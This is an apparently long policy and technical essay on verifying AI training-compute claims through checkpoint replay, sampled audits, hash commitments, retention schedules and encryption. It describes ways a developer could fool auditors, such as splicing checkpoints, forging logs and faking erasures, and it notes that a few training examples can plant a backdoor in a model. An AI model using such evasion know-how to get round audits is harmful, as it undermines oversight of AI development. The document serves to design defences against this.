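Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, argues that the total number of operations is too coarse a measure for policing an agreement between rival states. Such an agreement might ban certain uses of AI, allow only approved models to run, or require models to reason in a form that people can read. Inspectors can learn very little from a total about whether a state is obeying any of these rules. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every pass of data through a model, on the principle "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after". The evidence stays inside the developer's facility, and the other side receives only hashes. Inspectors can re-examine old records with newer software, so anyone who cheats has to anticipate methods that do not exist yet.

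The argument about totals is correct for the rules Cankaya has in mind. It also partly applies to domestic law, because a fixed total becomes less meaningful each year as developers learn to get more from the same computation. Scher and Thiergart list such progress among the main difficulties of verification.

The case for recording total computation is stronger than the case for keeping everything. Under the European and American laws now in force, certain duties depend on how much computation a developer uses, so an auditor must establish the total. If legislators later restrict training on some kind of data, they can require records of that data from then on. Recording every pass through a model would also mean recording what its users typed, and the Court of Justice has objected to general retention even of records that left out the content of people's messages. A thief who gets into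 the site could still steal evidence kept there to protect it from inspectors.

Cankaya presents the paper as a draft for others to correct and asks readers whether recording every pass is "trying too much". It almost certainly is for a compute threshold in a state statute, though perhaps not for a treaty between nuclear powers.

### How many checkpoints to store

For claims that need replay, the cost depends mostly on how often the developer saves a checkpoint. Four checkpoint schedules are plausible for the example run.

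| What the developer stores | Size | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at every step | 935 PB | The model's calculations at any step |
| Weights for the latest 100 steps | 81 TB | The same, but only for about ten minutes |
| Resumable checkpoints every 1,000 steps | 6.6 PB | Any part of the run, through long replays |
| Resumable checkpoints every 100 steps, for the latest week | 5.8 PB | Any part of the past week, through short replays |

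These sizes assume 1.15 million steps. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the batch size first doubled after 252 million tokens of training and reached 16 million tokens after 2.87 trillion. If every batch had held 16 million tokens, the run would have taken 975,000 steps. The weights at every step would then take up 790 PB, and the resumable checkpoints every 1,000 steps would take up 5.5 PB.

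Saving the weights at every step is not feasible, since it would fill Meta's 240 PB storage system almost four times over. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest keeping only the last 100 steps, which takes 81 TB, an amount they call modest for a cluster of this size. But each of the later steps takes about six seconds, so the auditor would have to request a step within ten minutes. They concede that for the auditor to sample from the whole run, the developer must either keep every step or be able to recreate the missing ones exactly from durable checkpoints.

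Weights alone also leave out much of what an auditor needs. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists what a replay needs from a checkpoint besides the weights and optimizer state: the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data. Keeping resumable checkpoints increases the 100-step window from 81 TB to 567 TB. It also makes the window a greater privacy risk for as long as it is kept, because a thief who has the optimizer states from before and after a step can work out that batch's gradient.

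Saving checkpoints further apart takes less storage but makes audits take more computation. To check one step, the auditor has to replay training from the nearest earlier checkpoint, which means about 500 steps on average if checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes the same tradeoff and adds that if the auditor compares hashes, the recreated state must match the original in every bit, so the replay needs consistent hardware and software.

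In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, saving a checkpoint every 100 of its 80,957 steps and hashing the full state at every step. The checkpoints are roughly 16 GB each, or about 13 TB in total. The researchers restarted several times because of engineering problems, and confirmed each restart by comparing the hashes of the repeated steps. The order of the data depends only on one random seed and the lists of source files, not on the number of chips. A developer that copies this design can therefore record the order in a few small files, though a replay still needs the training text.

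How much exact replay slows the work depends on the hardware the auditor wants to use. Donaghy and colleagues wanted anyone to be able to check a step on an ordinary computer, and getting identical results from different kinds of hardware took about five times as much computation as standard software. At that rate the example run would last most of a year. Exact repetition on the same kind of chip causes a much smaller slowdown. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured 1.6% to 8.2% on a model with 7 billion parameters, with larger slowdowns for longer passages. Their test left out a common way of splitting each layer across several chips. With that method, the settings they tried for exact results reduced communication speed by at least 64%. *DASH* (2026) reports that exact repetition can cut the throughput of one component, attention, by up to 37.9%, and recovers part of the loss through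 better scheduling.

A developer would probably accept an overhead of a few per cent but not a fivefold one, which means its checkpoints could be replayed exactly only on the generation of chips that produced them. Data centres replace chips every few years, so the archive may outlast those chips. The auditor could still accept an approximate match, but that would leave more room for forgery.

### How many segments to replay

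Call the training between two neighbouring checkpoints a segment. If a fraction f of the segments is false and the auditor replays k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the records are false, an auditor who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one false record. The auditor has to choose the sample after the developer can no longer change the records.

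Saving checkpoints ten times as often cuts the computation needed to audit the same number of segments to about a tenth. With checkpoints every 1,000 steps, the example run has about 1,150 segments, and replaying 300 of them would take about a quarter of the run's original computation. With checkpoints every 100 steps, it has about 11,500 segments, and replaying 300 would take 2.6%.

Sampling is unlikely to catch a small lie. If only one of the 11,500 segments is false, 300 checks have a 2.6% chance of finding it, and that segment can hold 1.6 billion tokens. Donaghy and colleagues cite research showing that a few examples are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. To rule out backdoors, an auditor would have to check every step, and Donaghy and colleagues propose sharing that work among many volunteers. Volunteers could do this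 for a small public model, but not for a secret one with 405 billion parameters.

A developer usually has to understate its computing power by a large amount to benefit. In the example run, it would have to hide about three-quarters of the training to get below 10^25 operations. If it spread the hidden training across three-quarters of the segments, four random checks would almost certainly find some of it.

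The developer might instead put all the hidden training into one segment, by reporting the start of a short run and then jumping to the weights of a much longer one. Random checks would probably miss the jump. Choi and colleagues simulated such a splice with their 124-million-parameter model. The distance between consecutive checkpoints rose sharply at the splice, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the data reported before the splice. A developer can record the size of each weight update in the metric log using very little storage, since it is only one number per step, and the auditor can use it to decide where else to look.

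Xia and colleagues tested how much logged loss and update size help an auditor, using fine-tuning runs of 200 steps. They ranked the steps by unusual changes in these two numbers and drew part of the audit sample from the top of the ranking. The top group included 9 of 15 steps on which they had altered the learning rate, but only one of 15 on which they had skipped the update. In timed audits of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using the ranking cut the auditor's work by 49% and 67% for two kinds of altered learning rate, but added 38% for skipped updates that fell outside the top group. The researchers set the sample sizes knowing where the false steps were, which a real auditor would not know. Because the developer writes the log, the auditor should use it to add checks to a random sample, not to replace it.

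An honest developer's run can also fail an exact replay. The Llama Team found six cases of silent data corruption in 54 days, but many more may have gone unnoticed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect roughly 100 to 1,000 in a run of this size, based on published error rates. Even 120 errors would affect about 1% of the 100-step segments if they were spread evenly, and an auditor who sampled 300 segments would find about three innocent mismatches. A developer who had falsified 1% of its segments would produce the same number. Cankaya recommends that both sides agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch. The investigators will need incident notes and records of which machines were involved, so the developer should keep those for at least as long as the related checkpoints.

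### Auditing as the run goes, or keeping everything

Shavit's proposal lets a developer delete transcripts after inspection, so frequent inspections would allow a much smaller archive. Shavit calculates that inspecting 771 chips a year, for a developer with 100,000 chips, would give a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end.

In the example run, an auditor could check the training one week at a time. The developer keeps a resumable checkpoint every 100 steps for the latest week, along with that week's 6.5 TB of text. At the end of the week, the auditor picks 30 segments at random and replays them, which would take about 480 chips, or 3% of the cluster, for the following week. Once the auditor approves the sample, the developer deletes the week's checkpoints except those it needs for its own work, and no longer needs to keep the text for the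 audit. Over the ten weeks of the run, the auditor checks 300 segments. Because the replays take a week, the developer holds up to two weeks of records at once, and checkpoint storage peaks at about 12 PB.

*SciCheck* (2026) tests a similar idea on very small models. Settling one epoch (one pass through the data) at a time took 5 to 17 times less storage than keeping every checkpoint until the end. Full verification took more computation than training the model again, so the storage result is the useful part. Large language models are trained on most of their text only about once, so the example uses weeks instead of epochs.

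An auditor who works this way can run only the tests that people have thought of at the time. If researchers discover a new way to forge checkpoints two years later, nobody can check the deleted files for it. The auditor must also be in place before training starts. Illinois requires an audit once a year, so a ten-week run could begin and end between two visits. With yearly audits, the developer would have to keep the text and checkpoints for up to a year to let the auditor choose any segment.

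Keeping every record leaves those questions open and may deter more cheating. Shavit notes that inspectors can keep some of their tests secret. A developer that has to preserve its records must also worry about tests that nobody has invented yet. But discovering cheating late may not undo the harm, because others may have copied the model by then. The chips needed for an exact replay may also be gone, and thieves could steal the archive while it is being kept.

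As a compromise between the two, the developer could delete most of the run after the weekly audits but keep 20 of the replayed segments, chosen by the auditor. The checkpoints at both ends of each segment would take about 230 TB, and the text about 130 GB, or 0.2% of the total. A new test on these segments would have an 88% chance of finding at least one false segment if 10% of the run were false, but only an 18% chance if 1% were. This is a reasonable safeguard against large frauds but a poor one against small ones. It is preferable to a full archive in most domestic regimes, though negotiators of a treaty between states that expect each other to cheat might reasonably decide otherwise.

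### Setting the period by expected loss

How long to keep each record depends on how quickly the harm from a theft declines. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, meaning that developers need a sixth of the computation to reach the same result. Suppose the value of a stolen recipe falls at the same rate, while the harm from stolen personal data stays constant. If h is the yearly chance of a breach, V the recipe's value at the start and P the harm from the personal data, the expected loss over T years is

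h × V × (1 − 6^−T) / ln 6 + h × P × T

The first term soon levels off. Over a long archive, 83% (1 − 1/6) of the recipe's total exposure falls in the first year, and 97% falls in the first two years. The second term grows by the same amount every year.

Suppose the chance of a breach is 2% a year, the recipe is worth $100 million at the start, and exposing the personal data would cause $10 million of harm.

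| Period | Expected loss from the recipe | Expected loss from personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $930,000 | $200,000 |
| Year 2 | $155,000 | $200,000 |
| Year 3 | $26,000 | $200,000 |
| Years 4 to 10 | $5,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Total | $1,116,000 | $2,000,000 |

Over ten years, the personal data accounts for the larger loss, although in a breach on the first day, exposing the recipe would do ten times more damage than exposing the personal data. Keeping the archive for two years instead of ten would avoid 80% of the loss from personal data but only 3% from the recipe.

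Someone drafting a retention rule can allow configuration files and metric logs to be kept for a long time, because they contain little personal data and soon lose most of their value to a rival. Training text needs a short retention period. The training recipe needs the strongest protection in its first year, when auditors will also want to see it most often, and shortening the retention period doesn't protect it during that year.

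The sixfold rate is the model's most doubtful assumption. Ho and colleagues measured efficiency, not the price of secrets, and a note about a failed experiment may save a rival time for longer than the rate implies. If the recipe's value only halved each year, the expected loss from it over ten years would be about $2.9 million, more than the $2 million from personal data. Three-quarters of the recipe loss would fall in the first two years, so shortening the archive to two years would avoid a quarter of it instead of 3%. That would weaken the case for keeping configuration files and metric logs for ten years, but would not change the case for deleting training text early. The model also holds the chance of a breach and the harm from personal data constant, though a breach may become more likely as an archive ages, and the harm may fall as people cancel leaked passwords.

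Some records do not fit the model of sensitivity declining with age. A checkpoint that can help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems stays dangerous even after newer models overtake it, at least until defences improve or equally capable models become public. The same applies to checkpoints from before safety training. The developer should replay and delete both kinds of checkpoint as early as the auditor allows, and keep the test results and a hash. Expert-written examples and data mixtures that the developer reuses in its next model start to lose their value only when the developer stops using them.

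The model also leaves out the benefit of keeping a record. In principle, the retention period should end when the expected harm from another year of exposure outweighs the benefit of being able to prove the claim for another year. Nobody can estimate that benefit precisely, but the last date on which a regulator could bring a case is a sensible upper limit for retention.

### A schedule for the example run

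The schedule below assumes that the law requires replay as well as a total, and that an auditor works during the run. If the law requires only a total, the developer can drop the rows for training text and checkpoints. For small experiments, it needs to keep only the scheduler entries that account for their chip-hours. The ten-year periods match the European Code's rule for documentation, although the Code does not cover the logs. A litigation hold suspends any deletion. Lawful erasure requests still apply, although erasure impairs replay somewhat.

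| Record | Detail | Period | Event that ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration and code | Every version, with its date | Ten years | Tenth anniversary of the model's release |
| Metric log | Loss, learning rate, update size and token count at each step | Ten years | Tenth anniversary of release |
| Scheduler and power logs | Every chip-hour, with codes in place of staff names | Ten years | Tenth anniversary of release |
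| Data order | Random seed, version of the loading software, list of files and their hashes | Ten years | Tenth anniversary of release |
| Incident notes: facts | Times, machines and restart points | Ten years | Tenth anniversary of release |
| Incident notes: diagnoses and failed fixes | Full text, with codes in place of staff names | Up to a year | Auditor's final report |
| Training text outside the retained segments | Exact tokens | About two weeks after use | Auditor's approval of that week |
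| Checkpoints outside the retained segments | Resumable, every 100 steps | About two weeks | Auditor's approval of that week |
| Twenty replayed segments | Exact text and the checkpoints at both ends | One to two years | Last date for disputing the final report |
| Final model | Weights without the optimizer state | As long as the model is in use | Withdrawal of the model and the end of its last audit |
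| Checkpoints with dangerous abilities | Resumable until replay, then only test results and a hash | Days, if the auditor can manage it | Completion of the replay |

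## Proving that records are unchanged without disclosing them

Under this schedule, the developer of the example run keeps its metric log for ten years, and nobody else has a copy. An auditor who opens the log in year eight needs to know that it is the one the software wrote during training. The developer can assure the auditor of this without showing anyone the log earlier, by handing over its hash during training. The hash function SHA-256 produces 32 bytes from a file of any size, and nobody knows how to find two files with the same hash.

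### Commit now, open later

In Shavit's proposal, the developer first reports only hashes of the settings, each checkpoint and, in order, each piece of training data. The auditor then chooses which parts to check, and the developer supplies those files inside a sealed computing cluster that both sides trust. Before re-running any training, the cluster hashes each file and compares the result with the reported hash. Hashes alone give the auditor little basis for choosing what to check, so the developer may also have to disclose a few facts, such as how far the weights moved between two checkpoints.

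A hash handed over on March 3 shows that the file existed by that date. The developer can still rewrite any record whose hash it has not yet handed over, so it should hand over hashes often. If it hands one over for each checkpoint, saved every 100 steps, the auditor gets a hash about every ten minutes for most of the example run. The whole run produces about 11,500 hashes, or 368 KB. A server processor can hash each chip's share of a checkpoint, about 350 MB, in about a second. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to hash six arrays from every layer at every step, which they estimate would slow training by 0.5% to 1.5%.

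Shavit also suggests that the developer commit to the settings and the ordered data before the run starts. Forging a transcript that ends at the real weights requires knowing those weights, which nobody does at that point. Committing in advance is harder for reinforcement learning, because much of the training data doesn't exist until the model produces it.

During the run, the developer can chain its records by including in each one the hash of the record before it. If someone then changes or removes a record, the hash in the next one no longer matches. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system for certifying training runs that also signs each record with a new key. The software derives each key from the last by a calculation that nobody can reverse, so an employee who steals the current key could sign false records from then on but couldn't re-sign earlier ones.

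### A tree of eight records

An auditor who wants to see one record shouldn't have to see the others, and a Merkle tree makes this possible. Write H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two items end to end. For eight records, r1 to r8, the developer calculates:

- h1 = H(r1), h2 = H(r2), and so on up to h8
- h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2), and in the same way h34, h56 and h78
- h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34) and h5678 = H(h56 ‖ h78)
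- root = H(h1234 ‖ h5678)

The developer gives the auditor only the root. If the auditor later asks for record 3, the developer shows r3 and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor hashes r3 to get h3, then joins h3 to h4 and hashes the result to get h34. The auditor does the same with h12 and h34 to get h1234, and then with h1234 and h5678. If the final hash equals the root, r3 is the third record the developer committed to.

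The path grows by one hash each time the number of records doubles. The example run's text divides into about 1.95 billion passages of 8,000 tokens, and the path for any one of them has 31 hashes, or 992 bytes.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use such trees to commit to a whole training plan with one value:

h_commit = H( H(arch_spec) ‖ MerkleRoot(dataset) ‖ MerkleRoot(w0) )

Here arch_spec is a machine-readable description of one training step, including the model's dimensions, the batch size and the random seeds, and w0 is the initial weights. The developer publishes h_commit before training. It can later open a single batch, or the initial weights of a single layer, without disclosing the rest. In an extended version, the developer also includes its promises in the hash, such as a maximum number of operations, so it can't secretly raise the limit during the run.

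### How a bare hash gives a document away

Hashing hides a record only from people who can't guess what it contains. Anyone who already has a document can hash it and look for the result on the developer's list. If a scheme reports a hash for each piece of data, an auditor could test any letter or medical note this way, and so could a thief who took the auditor's list. The check takes a fraction of a second, and a match is practically certain proof that the text was used, whereas even the strongest membership inference attacks are often wrong. A failure to match proves less, because one extra space changes the hash.

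Short records are worse, since an attacker can try every possibility. There are 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers, and one good graphics card can hash them all in seconds. A rival could attack the hash of a short configuration file in the same way, by trying likely values. The random seeds in arch_spec should prevent this if they are long and secret. Opening one record also exposes the next one to guessing. When the developer opens record 3, it has to show h4, and anyone who sees h4 can test guesses about record 4.

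Liu and Sharma make such tests possible on purpose, because they want anyone to be able to check whether, for example, exam questions got into a model's training data. Their software computes a fingerprint for every run of L consecutive tokens, d1 to dL:

F1 = d1 × a^(L−1) + d2 × a^(L−2) + … + dL (mod p)

The base a and the large prime p are fixed numbers. A website compares the fingerprints with those of known text collections and shows which collections the developer used. This is useful for an open research model.

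For private text it is much less safe than the paper's term "privacy-preserving" suggests. The next fingerprint, F2, covers tokens d2 to d(L+1), so the two overlap in all but two tokens, and a subtraction cancels the overlap:

F2 − a × F1 = d(L+1) − a^L × d1 (mod p)

Only two tokens remain unknown, each from a vocabulary of about 100,000. A computer can try every value for one and check whether the other is then a valid token, and if p is large enough, usually only one pair will fit. Because the published formula keeps the fingerprints in order, anyone who holds the full certificate and knows a and p, as anyone running the test must, can recover most of the text. A developer whose text contains personal data or secrets should not hand over fingerprints of this kind.

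### Deleting one record and its salt

The usual remedy is a salt, a secret string of random bytes that the developer hashes together with the record:

h4 = H(salt4 ‖ r4)

The developer opens the record by revealing both r4 and salt4. An outsider who has a copy of the document but not the salt can't test whether it matches the record.

Suppose the developer has to erase record 4. It deletes r4 and salt4 and keeps h4. The path for record 3 still runs through h4, h12 and h5678 to the same root, so the developer can still prove that the other seven records are unchanged. This works only if each record has its own salt. If the whole tree shared one salt, the developer would have to keep it to prove the other records, and anyone who obtained it could still recognise record 4. Deriving all the salts from a master key has the same flaw, because the key can regenerate the salt the developer deleted.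 Separate 32-byte salts for all 1.95 billion passages take up 62 GB, a thousandth of the space the text takes up.

Salts create one new way to cheat. If the data order depends on the hashes, as in Choi and colleagues' scheme, a developer that picks its own salts could keep drawing new ones until it got an order it liked. The auditor can prevent this by adding its own random number after the developer has committed.

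Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would publish their hashes on a public ledger, so European guidance on blockchains is relevant. A blockchain is a database that many computers copy so that nobody can change an entry unnoticed. In its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), final since July 7, the EDPB treats a salted hash of personal data as personal data too. Once the developer deletes the salt, the hash should no longer be linkable to the original data, provided that nobody has broken the algorithm or leaked the salt. The EDPB considers unsalted hashes generally too weak for personal data on a public blockchain. A developer also cannot cite the ledger's permanence to refuse an erasure request, because the EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse.

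The guidelines are not entirely consistent about whether to put hashes on a blockchain. One paragraph recommends keyed hashes and commitments when data must be stored there, while another advises against registering personal data in hashed form. The cautious course is to publish only the root, which covers two billion passages, and keep the individual hashes and salts in-house.

The EDPB is most favourable to perfectly hiding cryptographic commitments. Once the developer has deleted the data and the "witness", the secret random value used in the commitment, nobody can recover or even recognise the original data from what remains on the ledger. Using such a commitment does not guarantee compliance, however, and the EDPB declined requests in the public consultation to count specific cryptographic approaches as fully compliant.

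### Hiding and binding over ten years

A commitment is hiding if nobody can learn the record from it, and binding if the developer can't open it to a different record. No commitment can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding.

A commitment cannot be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding, as a toy example shows. To commit to a single digit, the developer adds a secret random digit and publishes the last digit of the sum. If it publishes 7, the record might be 3 with a secret of 4, or 9 with a secret of 8, or any other digit. An outsider learns nothing, however powerful their computer, but the developer can later claim that the record was any digit it likes. With any perfectly hiding commitment, every possible record fits the published value with some secret, so someone with unlimited computing power could find the secret that fits a false record. If only one record fits, the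 commitment is perfectly binding, but someone with unlimited computing power could find that record by trying them all.

Practical schemes rely on that search taking far too long. The Pedersen commitment, the best-known perfectly hiding scheme, is binding only while nobody can solve a mathematical problem that a large quantum computer could solve. A salted SHA-256 hash is neither perfectly hiding nor perfectly binding, but nobody has a practical attack on either property, and quantum computers would probably help an attacker much less.

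The choice matters for evidence that has to last ten years. The EDPB warns that every encryption system has a limited life of unknown length, and wants controllers to plan for replacing theirs. A developer can renew the binding property by committing to the same records and secrets again under a newer scheme while the old one is still sound. The auditor later checks both commitments, so a forger would have had to break the old scheme before the renewal date. Nobody can renew the hiding property, because anyone who copied the old commitments can keep attacking them, including commitments to records the developer has since erased.

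The developer should therefore use perfectly hiding commitments for passages with personal data, and renew them for as long as it keeps the text. Making one for every passage in the example run would take a few days on a single processor core. Salted hashes are good enough for logs and configuration files.

### What erasure does to a replay

Deleting one record leaves the others provable, but it can ruin a replay, because the calculation for a batch needs every passage in it. A batch in the later part of the example run holds about 2,000 passages. If the developer has erased 0.1% of all passages at random, the chance that a given batch is intact is

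0.999^2,000 ≈ 13.5%

An exact replay also has to run from one checkpoint to the next. With checkpoints every 100 steps, it needs all 100 batches between them.

| Share of passages erased | Erased in the whole run | Intact batches | Intact 100-step segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,950 | 99.8% | 82% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 19,500 | 98% | 13.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 195,000 | 82% | Practically none |
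| 1 in 1,000 | 1.95 million | 13.5% | None |

Even the second row is quite plausible. Hong and colleagues' estimate for CommonPool implies 1.1 to 1.6 CVs or cover letters per 100,000 images. If the example run's developer deleted documents that were equally common in its text, only 4% to 12% of the segments would still replay exactly. A single request may also remove more than one passage, since popular web text often exists in many copies.

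The damage from erasure depends on how long the developer holds the text. Under the weekly audits described earlier, the developer deletes nearly all the text within about two weeks, so erasure mainly affects the 20 segments it retains for a year or two. About 16 of the 20 would still replay exactly if one passage per million were erased, but none would at one per 10,000. A developer without an on-site auditor has to keep everything until a yearly visit, so it would face the full damage.

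Erasing text does little to weaken a claim about computing power. The developer can keep the length of each erased passage, so the total token count stays correct.

If the developer stored a passage's contribution to the batch correction before erasing the passage, an auditor could add it back in and complete the replay. However, the stored correction would be the gradient of only one or two passages, which is what an attacker needs to reconstruct their text.

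### Replaying around the gaps

The auditor can replay the segment without the erased passages and accept an approximate result. The hash still confirms that the stored checkpoint is the one the developer committed to, and the auditor then measures how far the replayed weights are from it. Choi and colleagues divide that distance by the distance training covered:

error = distance(replayed end, recorded end) / average of distance(start, replayed end) and distance(start, recorded end)

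An error of 0.01 means the replay missed by about 1% of the distance the weights moved. The auditor has to decide how large an error to accept.

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence for a strict limit on error. In the attacks studied, a cheat replaces a batch with other examples that would have changed the weights in nearly the same way, typically by drawing many random batches and choosing the closest. The forged batches produced much larger errors than the small rounding differences that arise when training is honestly repeated, often by several orders of magnitude. An auditor who allows only for rounding differences would therefore catch all the attacks tested.

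Honest erasures make such a strict limit impossible, because removing passages changes a batch's contents. Leaving out 2 of 2,000 passages would change the batch's total correction by 0.1% if every passage's correction were identical, and by about √(2/2,000), or 3%, if the corrections were unrelated to each other. A limit loose enough to allow errors of that size would also allow better forgeries. Larger batches may make forgery easier. Suliman and colleagues cite a proof that, as batches grow indefinitely, a forger who can sample freely from the same kind of data becomes almost certain to find a match.

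The auditor can partly compensate by running Choi and colleagues' memorization test on the surviving text and comparing the jump for each declared passage with the jumps for text held back from training. If the model trained on the declared passages, far fewer than a tenth of them should score as low as the bottom tenth of the held-back passages. About a tenth of any declared passages missing from training should score that low, so if 3% of all declared passages do, at most about 30% (3% divided by 10%) were missing. This bound is loose, and the auditor can't test passages that no longer exist.

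An auditor can avoid the problem by checking records before they are erased. If the auditor replays a segment within two weeks and signs the result, that result still holds after later deletions. The GDPR gives a developer a month to respond to an erasure request, so the audit can usually finish first, although the developer must not delay an erasure without good reason.

Liu and Sharma's system checks updates at a time that suits erasure, though they didn't design it for that purpose. After each update, the software hashes its commitments to the states before and after, and uses the result to decide whether to replay the update immediately. It replays about 1% of updates, and the developer can't tell which ones until it has committed to the outcome. The system slowed training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19%, and in tests on smaller models it caught nearly all tampering on the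 scale of known data-poisoning attacks. Its main weakness is that the checking program runs on the developer's own machines. The security of the fast version depends on the assumption that the developer can't reverse-engineer deliberately obscured software. Using an auditor with separate chips removes the need for that assumption but costs more.

A third option is to fill some segments before training with text that nobody is likely to want erased, such as statutes or very old books. These segments would replay exactly for years, but the developer would know which ones they were and could cheat only in the others. They would also give the model long stretches of unusual text, which might affect its training. A few such segments could still be useful for measuring how far an honest replay drifts on the auditor's hardware, and so for deciding how much drift to allow in other segments.

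Checking before erasure is clearly the best of these options for any claim that depends on replay. It requires an auditor during the run, and after the deletion, later auditors have only the first auditor's signature to rely on. If nobody checked before the records were erased, approximate replay is the only option left.

### Claimed erasures as a hiding place

A dishonest developer can also use erasure requests to cheat. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) points out that retraining a model to honour a request is often so expensive that the developer may be tempted to leave the model almost unchanged and forge a training log that seems to comply. It argues that the forged batches would have to contain highly unusual data, which an auditor might detect with statistical tests. A developer could instead train on a forbidden document, commit to it truthfully, and then delete the document and its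 salt, falsely claiming that someone requested the erasure. This is harder to detect because the auditor has no text to test and nobody can open the remaining hash.

A developer could also use false erasures to prevent exact replay altogether. One false erasure in each 100-step segment is enough. In the example run, that would be 11,500 passages, or about six in every million.

A drafter can limit both tricks by requiring a dated receipt for every erasure. The receipt would list the passage's place in the data order, its hash and length, the dates of the request and the deletion, and the type of reason given. It should not contain a name, a web address or a quotation, since any of these could link the hash back to a person. The developer adds the receipt to its chain of records and gives the auditor the chain's new hash the same day, so it can't later invent a backdated receipt.

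The developer must hand over all its receipts before the auditor draws the sample, and must then open every sampled passage that has no receipt. If a genuine request arrives after the draw, the auditor checks the passage before the developer deletes it. To test whether the receipts are honest, a data-protection authority could compare some of them with the original requests. When the developer says it discovered the problem itself, there is no request to compare, so the auditor could instead run the developer's filter on fresh text from the same sources and see whether it flags passages at a similar rate.

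The law can cap the number of gaps a segment may have and still count as verified, even though it can't limit how many people may have their data erased. With a cap of 0.1%, a segment of 200,000 passages could have 200 gaps. Above that, the auditor would have to rely on an earlier check or treat the segment as unverified. Because developers shuffle their data, genuine erasures should be spread fairly evenly. If the average is 200 per segment, a segment would rarely exceed about 240 by chance, so one with 300 would need explaining, as would a burst of receipts just before a draw.

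A cap of 0.1% still allows 15.6 billion hidden tokens across the run. That hardly matters for a claim about computing power, but it is far more than a developer would need to plant a backdoor. The cap also wouldn't stop a developer from placing one false erasure in every segment. Regardless of the receipts, an auditor who cares about small amounts of forbidden data has to check the data before erasure.

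### True when made

A commitment protects a record only against later changes. Suppose the example run's developer logged a false running token count every night, ending at 3.7 trillion instead of 15.6 trillion, so that it could report 9 × 10^24 operations. If it also committed to the log every night, the hashes would all match the false log. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that without an independent witness, the developer produces all the commitments itself and could invent a consistent set for calculations that never took place, so their system includes an independent recording device. Shavit also concedes that a company's published hashes would not prove that it had trained no other models in secret.

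Early commitment makes lying harder because the developer has to choose its false figures before it knows which steps the auditor will replay, and every later checkpoint, log entry and receipt has to agree with them.

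## Encrypting stored records and sharing out the keys

A commitment fixes what a record contains, but anyone who copies the record can still read it. Encryption turns the record into ciphertext, which looks like random bytes to anyone without the key. The developer can then concentrate on guarding a 32-byte key instead of a 5.7 TB checkpoint. But if the developer loses the key, auditors can't read the record, and it is useless as evidence.

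### A key for every record

The developer of the example run would give each record its own random key and encrypt it with AES-256, a standard cipher for stored data. A checkpoint needs only one key. Training text needs a key for each passage of 8,000 tokens, so that the developer can erase one passage without losing the others. The developer encrypts each passage together with its salt, so destroying the key makes both unreadable. Encryption takes little compute, since server processors have built-in instructions for AES and can encrypt one chip's share of a checkpoint, about 350 MB, in a fraction of a second.

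A segment of 100 training steps holds about 200,000 passages, so its passage keys fill a table of 6.4 MB. The software encrypts that table with a master key for the segment. The developer keeps the master keys in a hardware security module, a device that encrypts and decrypts inside its casing and wipes its keys if somebody forces it open. Software outside the device can send it a request to decrypt a table, but can't copy the master key.

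When someone has a passage erased, the software writes a new key table without that passage's key, encrypts the table with a new master key, and deletes the old master key from the device and any spare device. Old backups of the table still contain the passage's key, but nobody can open them without the old master key.

When the retention period ends, the developer destroys the segment's master key and the key of each checkpoint, a method called cryptographic erasure. This takes moments, whereas overwriting the segment's 11 TB of checkpoints would take hours, and it also makes copies on forgotten disks and tapes unreadable. It fails if anyone copied the key beforehand or stored the file unencrypted. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) accepts the method for wiping storage devices, but warns against relying on it if the device held sensitive data before encryption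 was switched on. A cautious developer would also delete the ciphertext as soon as practical, in case the cipher is broken one day.

For every use of a master key, the device should log who asked, for which segment, when, and who approved it. The developer should add these entries to its chain of hashed records. The developer can also use the log to limit requests. A weekly audit opens 30 segments, so a request for a 31st could require approval from a second person.

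### Who can still get in

Encryption protects well against someone who steals a disk, finds a backup tape or breaks into a storage company that has no keys. The EU's GDPR also exempts a company from notifying each person affected by a breach if encryption made the data unintelligible to the thief.

Encryption does little against an insider whose job includes reading the records. Linwei Ding had working access to the Google files he took, and a storage system that decrypts files for authorised users would have decrypted them for him too. It would also decrypt them for a hacker who had taken over an employee's account. Access limits and logs can reduce how much such a person takes, and may help to identify them afterwards.

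A court can order the developer to decrypt its records. American discovery covers documents in a party's "possession, custody, or control", and a developer with a contractual right to recall its keys from another holder probably still has control of the records. A litigation hold also has to include the keys, since destroying the key to relevant records destroys the evidence in them.

A thief can also copy ciphertext today and wait for a way to break it. As far as anyone knows, even a large quantum computer could not search through every possible AES-256 key. But it could break the older public-key methods that much software uses to send keys between machines, and a thief who had recorded that traffic would then get the key. The developer can avoid this by using the quantum-resistant methods that NIST standardised in 2024, or by carrying the keys by hand.

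If someone broke the encryption after ten years, a training recipe would have lost nearly all its value, but the break could still expose medical histories and dangerous checkpoints.

### Any three of five

If only one person or device holds the key, it can be lost in one accident or exposed by one theft. Giving copies to five people makes loss less likely but theft more likely. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key into five shares so that any three rebuild it and any two reveal nothing about it.

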